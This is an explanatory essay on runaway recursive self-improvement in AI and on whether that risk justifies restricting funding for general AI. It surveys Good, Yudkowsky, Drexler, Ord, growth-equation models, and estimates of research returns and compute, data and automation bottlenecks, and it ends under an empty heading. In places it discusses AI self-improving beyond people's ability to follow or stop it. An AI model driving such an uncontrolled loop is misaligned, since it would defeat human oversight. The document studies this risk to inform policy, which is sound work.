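# Runaway self-improvement in AI: how well the risk is understood, and whether it justifies restricting the funding of general AI

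## What is runaway self-improvement, and what counts as funding general AI?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. The term covers every degree of human involvement, from a programmer who accepts a few lines of AI-written code to a laboratory where AI does all the research. Runaway self-improvement is the extreme case, in which each improvement speeds up the next until people can neither follow the process nor stop it. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It might in principle stay under human control, in which case it would not be a runaway.

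AI companies already use their systems to help develop the next ones. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk. The sample was small, and the result depends a good deal on which experts the surveyors asked.

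Some researchers argue that nobody yet understands this process well enough to run it safely, and that governments, donors and investors should restrict funding for general AI until somebody does. Others argue that the case for expecting a runaway is too speculative to justify restrictions now.

### Good's argument

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

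1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

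The third line is fairly secure. If people built the machine, and it is a better designer than people, it ought to be able to improve on their work, provided that better machines are possible. The fourth line needs much more, because it requires the improvement to repeat, a step that Good left implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the last. But each AI could add less than the one before, or take longer to do it, and then the chain would produce steady progress or none. J. S. Hall made a similar point about machines at the human level. Even if people can, given enough time, build an artificial intellect equal to their own, and that intellect can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either people or the machine can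 improve without limit.

Good also assumed that the bottleneck in machine design is thinking, but building a better machine also requires running experiments and making chips. His starting point, however, is stronger than the argument requires. The loop needs an AI that is good at AI research, even if it is mediocre at law or poetry.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not offer any of this as a reason for delay. His optimism was conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

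### Three things under one name

Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand itself, improve itself, and use each improvement to make further ones. In his default scenario, a single seed AI modifies itself until it becomes a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. He expected this to happen extremely fast. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, gives the Gödel machine as the rigorous version. This is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that doing so would serve its goal. By the time Yampolskiy (2015) wrote *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, there was enough work on self-improving programs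 to survey.

In AI companies, AI does part of the research and people do the rest. Engineers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that they have done so for years. If AI did all of the research, each system would design its successor without human help. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, no AI model could do this as of mid-2026, though large models could already build small ones unaided.

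All three are called RSI, which causes confusion. Fortune reports that some leading companies use the term whenever AI feeds back into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that pursues such improvement with full autonomy. One company could therefore announce that RSI has arrived while another says it is years away, even if they agree on all the facts. Ord uses the term for the whole range, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. That usage is more helpful because it leaves open how far the process goes.

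### Why automated research needs no self-rewriting program

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that an intelligence explosion could happen without anything like Yudkowsky's seed AI. AI improves through research and development, which consists of many tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks (standard tests of ability), searching for better network designs and laying out chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything. People do these tasks, so if progress in AI lets companies automate human tasks in general, it will let them automate these too, one at a time. Each task they automate can speed up work on the others.

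If this automation were completed, all AI research would run without people, even though no program had edited itself. Similarly, a lathe can cut the parts for a better lathe without changing itself. Drexler pointed out that software companies already work this way. A released AI system can be a fixed piece of software. Its developers collect data from many running copies, use it to train a new version centrally, test that version and send it out to replace the old one. Combining these steps in one self-modifying agent would be harder, and Drexler saw no benefit in doing so.

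His argument depends on the hypothesis that AI will come to automate all human tasks, and anyone who doubts this may doubt that the last few research tasks will ever be automated. But his argument does remove one reason for complacency. He complained that people who tied the intelligence explosion to self-rewriting agents had grown complacent because such agents looked remote.

Drexler also believed that automated research would be easier to control than a seed AI, partly because he expected companies to keep the systems that develop AI apart from the products they sell. In practice, though, Anthropic sells its general-purpose model, Claude, to programmers and uses the same model to write most of its own code. His central point still holds because the copy of Claude that writes the code does not change while it writes.

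### One trip round the loop

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI systems of the day. Suppose a researcher at one has an idea for making a model learn more from the same data. Programmers turn the idea into code and try it on a toy model, small enough to train quickly. If the toy model improves, systems engineers rework the method to run at production scale, while other staff find or generate new training data. The company then carries out the full training run, which is large and expensive. Safety teams test the resulting model, and the company releases it to customers and its own employees. Those employees now have a better tool for finding and testing the next idea, and the cycle begins again. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

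AI can contribute at any of these points, and in 2026 it does most in the early ones. Joe Spisak, a researcher at Reflection AI, says in a Hindustan Times article that a frontier system can increasingly take a rough sketch of an idea, design an experiment, run it on a toy model and produce a plan for running it at full scale. The models finish this sort of work in about 30 minutes, while people take hours. Other jobs look much further off, such as negotiating with the owner of a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

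The same article contains a well-documented example. In 2019 OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 advanced chips to train its language model GPT-2. Early in 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, trained a chatbot of about the same ability in three hours on a single computer with eight chips, and some months of further work cut the time to just over two hours. In March he gave the task to an AI agent called Autoresearch. Within two days the agent had cut the training time to one hour and 48 minutes, and five days later to one hour and 39 minutes, 18% less than Karpathy's own result. Among other changes, it chose better starting values for the training run and widened the span of text that the model attends to. Karpathy said that none of the changes was particularly novel, though he had missed them himself.

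This shows AI doing the experimental stage of the loop better than a very skilled person, though on a small model, with a single number to reduce and a goal that Karpathy had chosen. The work did not complete the loop, because a chatbot at the level of GPT-2 cannot help improve Autoresearch.

### Software and chips

Everything in Karpathy's example happened in software. Better algorithms, data and training methods let a company get more out of chips it already owns. A larger example from 2025 is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms. It found a new way to spread work across Google's data centres that saved 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, which sped up the training of Google's main language model by 1%.

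AI can also improve the supply of compute, the computing hardware and time that companies use to train, test and run their systems. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops here, in addition to the one in software. AI helps design better chips in the chip technology loop and helps make more of them in the chip production loop.

The loops run at very different speeds. A company can quickly copy a software improvement to all its machines, and the longest wait is for a new model to finish training. A new chip design has to be manufactured before any model can run on it, and increasing production requires building new factories, which is the slowest step. For this reason, and because companies will probably automate software research first, *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats an explosion from software alone as the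 first possibility. If software gains proved too weak to sustain one, adding improvements in chip technology could still be enough, and if not, adding improvements in production could be.

The difference matters for policy. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, while an explosion that needed all three loops would spread it across many industries and countries. A software explosion might also happen on chips a company has already paid for, and a limit on spending for new chips would then come too late. How far software can improve without more compute is disputed, and much of the case for and against a runaway depends on the answer.

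### General AI and the money behind it

General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translating text or recognising faces. The border between them is not always clear. Drexler observed that a translation system might draw on broad knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still only translate.

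The border between general and narrow AI also doesn't separate the research that feeds the loop from the research that doesn't. Drexler's early examples of automated AI research were narrow programs that searched for better network designs or training settings. A restriction on funding general AI would not affect such tools, but it would cover a general system that nobody used for AI research. General AI and the research that feeds the loop still overlap heavily, because a system, or a set of systems, that could do every job in the trip described above, from mathematical theory to haggling over data, would be most of the way to general AI.

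Some funding for general AI comes from governments, through grants, contracts and state laboratories. Good listed the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton, which the British state paid for, as one of his two addresses. Some comes from donors who expect no financial return. Yudkowsky published his 2001 book through the Singularity Institute, a charity that asked its readers for tax-deductible donations and hoped to build a seed AI itself.

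Private money comes from investors, lenders and paying customers. Some of it now goes explicitly to RSI. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) describes a start-up that was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars to automate AI research, founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher. A developer with large sales can pay for its next training run out of revenue, so a rule that restricted only investment would still let it fund a good deal of development.

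A funding restriction is any rule or decision that withholds, caps or attaches conditions to government, foundation or private money for developing general AI. A government can cut its own grants through its budget, and a foundation can do so by a board vote, but withholding private money against its owners' wishes takes a law. Restrictions can also apply to the research itself. Ord lists close monitoring, a requirement to keep meaningful human control, limits on how fast capability may rise each month, pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches to recursive self-improvement. A funder could write any of these into the terms of a grant or investment, so that the money stops if the developer breaks them.

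## How could AI that improves AI produce ever faster gains?

When AI improves AI, progress can speed up, hold steady or fade. Savings that earn compound interest at a fixed rate keep growing, but every doubling takes the same time. For gains to come ever faster, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. Better AI shortens the time by doing more research, but discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, which lengthens it.

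Researchers usually weigh these effects with an equation from growth economics. The equation leaves out much, but it gives an exact condition for acceleration.

### Jones's growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how technology advances. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI, as does Ord. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. With ^ standing for "to the power of", the equation is:

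dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is efficiency, the amount of work a system gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work among researchers. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, some researchers repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.

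The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would add the same percentage to A every year. At β = 0.4, that percentage falls by about 24% each time A doubles. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because the population has also grown exponentially, supplying more and more researchers.

### When the researchers run on chips

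AI researchers differ from human ones in that their own discoveries can increase their number. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals the compute available for it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × A

Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

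Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

The last exponent determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, even if the company buys no more chips. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

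During steady growth, each doubling of research labour brings r doublings of efficiency. While people do the research, the extra labour has to come from outside. Once AI does it, doubling efficiency also doubles the research labour. If r is 1.5, that leads to another one and a half doublings of efficiency and the process speeds up, whereas if r is 0.67, it leads to only two thirds of a doubling.

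People look to past progress to forecast whether AI progress will accelerate. The conventional inference is that if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, an explosion will follow once AI does the research (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r, the ratio of these two growth rates, are above 1, but with wide margins of error.

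Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio λ/β is 1.5, while Ord's r is 1.2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but their values are otherwise not interchangeable.

The value of r also does not determine how fast the loop runs at the start. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore estimate the initial speed-up separately. Drawing partly on surveys of AI researchers, they guess that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If the loop started at eight times the old pace, it would still produce several years' worth of software progress in its first year with r just below 1. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even when r is too low for gains to keep getting faster.

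### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency (A) takes six months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), by the growth-rate formula, so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, that factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.871. The second doubling takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5, and the tenth only 1.7. The ten together form a geometric series:

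6 × (1 − 0.871^10) / (1 − 0.871) ≈ 35 months

If λ and β are equal, the factor is 1 and ten doublings take 60 months. Swapping the two values makes the factor 2^0.2, or about 1.149, and ten doublings then take about 121 months. These values of λ and β are illustrations, not estimates.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
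| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.871 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.149 | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In each case, efficiency rises to 1,024 times its starting level. But one company gets there in under three years and another takes ten, although they started at the same speed and their parameters differ by only 0.2. This sensitivity is worrying because researchers can measure λ and β only roughly.

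In the accelerating case, the total time never exceeds about 46 months, however many doublings there are. In theory, A therefore passes every finite level before then. Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph, it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve climbs towards without crossing.

Davidson and Houlden derive the same doubling rule but adjust it for limited compute. Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and extra labour helps less if that compute is fixed, so they multiply λ by a factor α (alpha) between 0 and 1. If α were one half in the accelerating case above, λ would in effect fall from 0.6 to 0.3. That is below β, so the gains would slow down. How much experiments constrain research is one of the main disputes about r.

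### The models of Solomonoff and Moravec

Computer scientists reached a similar result before economists took up the question. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the price of computing, which was then halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once a machine could match a human scientist, money could buy more such machines. When the artificial scientists equalled the human ones in number, the price would halve every two years, and adding more machines would shorten that time further.

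His equations track two quantities, the size of the computer science community, c, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x. Both start at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

The number 0.1733 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by four, so x doubles every four years as long as c stays at 1. With any positive level of spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. It takes 4.62 years if a year's budget would buy, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

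In Solomonoff's model, a 99% cut in AI spending makes the explosion take less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computing cheaper in the meantime. But the model assumes that this progress doesn't depend on the AI budget, so a funding restriction that also slowed chip development would delay the explosion longer than he calculated.

Solomonoff did not believe his equations held all the way to infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations break down as one approaches them. A hundredfold increase in the scientific community within about 11 years was enough for his argument, and he thought that was very likely.

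In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much one could weaken such assumptions before the singularity disappeared. He first assumed that every step in knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people do all the research at a steady pace, computer speed then grows exponentially, as it did under Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. If computers contribute in proportion to their speed, knowledge grows steadily at first, then curves upwards like an exponential, and finally reaches a singularity. Someone with data only from the middle stretch could easily mistake the curve for ordinary exponential growth.

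Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He found that some much weaker versions still led to a singularity. Growth was only exponential if total computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but a singularity occurred if it rose with the square of knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec located the threshold more exactly. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that under the equation dx/dt = x^p, any exponent p even slightly above 1 produces a singularity. If x starts at 1, the singularity arrives at time 1 for an exponent of 2, at time 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and at time 100 for an exponent of 1.01. So a loop that only just passes the threshold would look exponential for a long time, and something could well stop it before the singularity. Moravec also found that if dx/dt =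 x × (1 + log x), x grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but has no singularity.

Sandberg (2009) argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a model shouldn't be dismissed just because it ends in infinity. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also have singularities, which physicists take to mark the limits of theories that are very accurate elsewhere. Sandberg also describes a case closer to this one. Several researchers found that the growth of the human population fitted a hyperbola, the curve that the equation above produces when p is 2, and that curve would have reached infinity at a definite date. Everyone knew the model would eventually fail, and the population stopped following it after 1970, but it had fitted a long stretch of history before then. A model of AI progress could fail in the same way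 and still be right about a few alarming years.

### Why the generation time matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain took effect immediately. Real AI improves in steps, one for each cycle of the loop. Ord's main result is that the length of a cycle, called the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the amount by which that trip raises A. Ord proves that A reaches a singularity if both of the following conditions hold, and only then:

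- The trips get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In symbols, the sum ΣTₙ converges. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for his paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount. In symbols, the sum ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

He illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's idea. Suppose AI has taken over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Speed also doubles every time, which satisfies the second condition, and the singularity occurs at the end of year four.

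A singularity requires infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the trips take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ and so on, their total length still grows without limit. Only finitely many trips then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite, and a gain of just 1/n on the nth trip is enough for a singularity.

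The same reasoning applies if the generation time has a minimum. If no trip can take less than a month, a year holds at most 12 trips, and 12 finite gains make a finite total. But growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose every trip takes exactly six months, and the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After two years A has risen 32,768-fold. The average doubling took six months during the first trip and about three weeks during the fourth. If the pattern continues, doubling times fall towards zero, but A remains finite at every date.

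The doublings in the worked example above fit into 46 months only if the generation time shrinks along with the doubling time. If a company could not build a new system in less than three months, the later doublings would have to arrive several at a time, and progress would fall behind the curve that the continuous equation gives.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can get arbitrarily close to zero. They vary widely between parts of AI development. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and replacing the technique that prints the most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out quickly if nothing else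 changes.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more hopeful about shortening the long loops. They point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and suggest that AI could keep speeding them up. Ord accepts that this could shorten generation times substantially, but he expects each loop to reach some minimum length. Both could be right for a while, and they would then disagree about where the minimum lies. A minimum training run of either an hour or a month would rule out a singularity, but a month would leave people much more time to react.

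Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default for an intelligence explosion. He also suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which they could do without settling the harder questions about how to measure intelligence.

### How the acceleration would end

Because generation time has a floor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, human research drives exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, if each trip still adds the same percentage. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

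Even the best possible reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. AI might stop improving long before that point. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their limits, training data might lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills, or the first system in the chain might have a weakness that stalls its successors.

Davidson and Houlden build a ceiling into their model by subtracting a fixed amount from r after each doubling, until r reaches zero and progress stops. They guess that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before this happens. Using this range and their guesses for r and the initial speed-up, they estimate about a 60% chance that the software loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses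 more than ten years into less than one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, which seems right, since the distance to the ceiling is largely guesswork.

None of this makes rapid growth safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. People could lose the ability to follow events well before it matters whether the growth curve has a vertical asymptote.

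### More labour or more intelligence

In the standard model, A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so when A doubles, the company has twice as much AI labour of the same quality. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. This is difficult partly because there is no agreed measure of intelligence to put into the equation.

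Chan and colleagues face this problem when they ask what a doubling of A does in practice. If software needs less compute to run, labour increases because the same chips support more copies. If software needs less compute to train, the company can instead use its existing compute to build a more capable system. The equation then applies only if greater capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. The assumption may be too cautious, because a very large number of mediocre researchers might never do the work of one genius. In that case, a modest gain in ability could be worth more than any number of copies. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound for this reason. AI could always work on making its successors smarter when that produced greater gains than making them more efficient.

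The standard model is probably too generous in another respect, because its fixed exponent λ implies that a large enough research team could make progress at any speed. Trammell objects that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. If tools for dividing and coordinating research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, his model still produces the usual explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or growth only rises to a higher, steady rate.

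The simple equation also treats compute as fixed, although a company whose AI improves can earn more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research, and lets advances in one field of research speed up others. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5% of other research automated, growth reaches a singularity within six years. A funding restriction could weaken this feedback because part of it depends on money.

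## What could stop the gains from accelerating?

The simplest form of the growth equation assumes that AI does all the research and that only the difficulty of finding new ideas slows progress. But a developer could also run short of training data or compute for experiments. Some research tasks could resist automation, and training a new model takes months. Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome all of these obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. There is hardly any direct evidence on hard-to-automate tasks or training time.

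### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of drug development in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

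These figures are a weaker reason to expect AI progress to fade than they seem, because they also imply a high value of r, the returns to research effort. If chips doubled in performance every two years, they went through 21.5 doublings over the period, while the eighteen-fold rise in research is only about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced roughly five doublings of performance, so r was about 5. This shows that r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. However, Bloom's measure of research includes equipment as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower.

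The main estimates of r for AI software come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with existing estimates of growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The 90% ranges are wide. For language models, the range is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two subfields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 there.

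Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each subfield, so they had to assume progress was steady.

Their second method uses data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, total input grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

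### How fast a tenfold speed-up could come

Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on papers to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

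The value of λ is a problem because anything above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. If the ratio stays the same and λ falls to 0.6, as in the worked example earlier, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 37 months. Their OpenAI estimate also has efficiency tripling each year, which implies that the first doubling takes about seven and a half months. With both changes, reaching a tenfold pace takes just over five years.

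The gains could also come faster than estimated, because the estimate leaves out any immediate jump when AI takes over the research, which might be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the number of tokens (short pieces of text) its chips could generate in a day, about ten trillion, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

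Tom Davidson and a co-author argue in *Rebooting the singularity* that AI research labour grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies of an AI. A commenter on their draft objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, while human researchers bring different training and ideas. One of them replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring more and more people has to accept less talented ones. Both points seem right, and past data can't settle how much millions of copies would add, because economists have tested the growth equation only on economies that grow by a few percent a year, with nothing like a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers.

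### Whether thinking can replace experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) treats three uses of chips as separate possible bottlenecks: running the AI researchers, running their experiments, and training the next model. As the AI researchers multiply, they may have to wait for free chips before they can test their ideas.

How much a shortage of compute would slow progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for the shortage. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) argues that with σ below 1, a software explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves.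 In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests compute can replace labour. On this measure, σ was 2.58, well above 1.

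They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more of these experiments.

So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. The data cannot settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result.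 The higher estimate is also uncertain, since another way of calculating compute prices reduces it to 0.89.

Small experiments may be enough. Developers can already use very small training runs to predict how well much larger ones will do, and AI researchers might find better ways to do this. But small tests can undervalue ideas that work best at scale. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small gains with little. More efficient software may not help either. It reduces the compute needed for experiments, but Chan and colleagues point out that it makes large training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

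Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, with σ equal to 1, in which compute slows progress without setting an absolute limit. They estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute makes up about two thirds of research input. If compute stays fixed while labour grows, r falls to about a third of its value. Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become about 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for acceleration. Even a moderate dependence on compute could therefore prevent the acceleration that the original estimates seem to support.

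A limit on acceleration might still be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at a σ of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would rule out a singularity, but 30 times the present pace would still be an intelligence explosion. The limit is extremely sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, research can at most double at a σ of 0.5, but it can rise up to 512-fold at 0.9.

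### Where new training data would come from

AI has depended heavily on text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found another source of training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts succeed, and the model learns from the results. This should work well for much of AI research, because an AI agent can change a training method and quickly see whether the result improves. It works less well in biology, where a test may require a slow and expensive experiment with an unclear result.

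It is also unclear how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely. But they note that AI can improve data too, by filtering it, checking it and writing more varied problems. The greater danger may be that a model trained on problems with automatic checks gets better at those problems and not much else. An AI could then become excellent at AI research while lagging in other fields.

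### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose AI can do nine tenths of the work in every research project, and people have to do the remaining tenth. Even if the AI does its part instantly, the same people can complete at most ten times as many projects as before. If the human part falls to one hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times as many.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of software improvement. Greater efficiency lets AI do more work per chip on tasks it can already do, while greater capability also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that only people can do increasingly limit what the extra AI labour can achieve. The model leaves out the limits on compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether an intelligence explosion would happen under those limits.

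Davidson and colleagues, whose model of explosive growth includes hardware as well as software, find that bottlenecks from hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. This is a useful mathematical condition, but not a forecast. Researchers lack data on which tasks will stay difficult and how much they will slow everything else. GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, still fails some research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days. It is hard to tell whether the next model will fix these failures or whether a few will persist for years.

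### Training and testing take time

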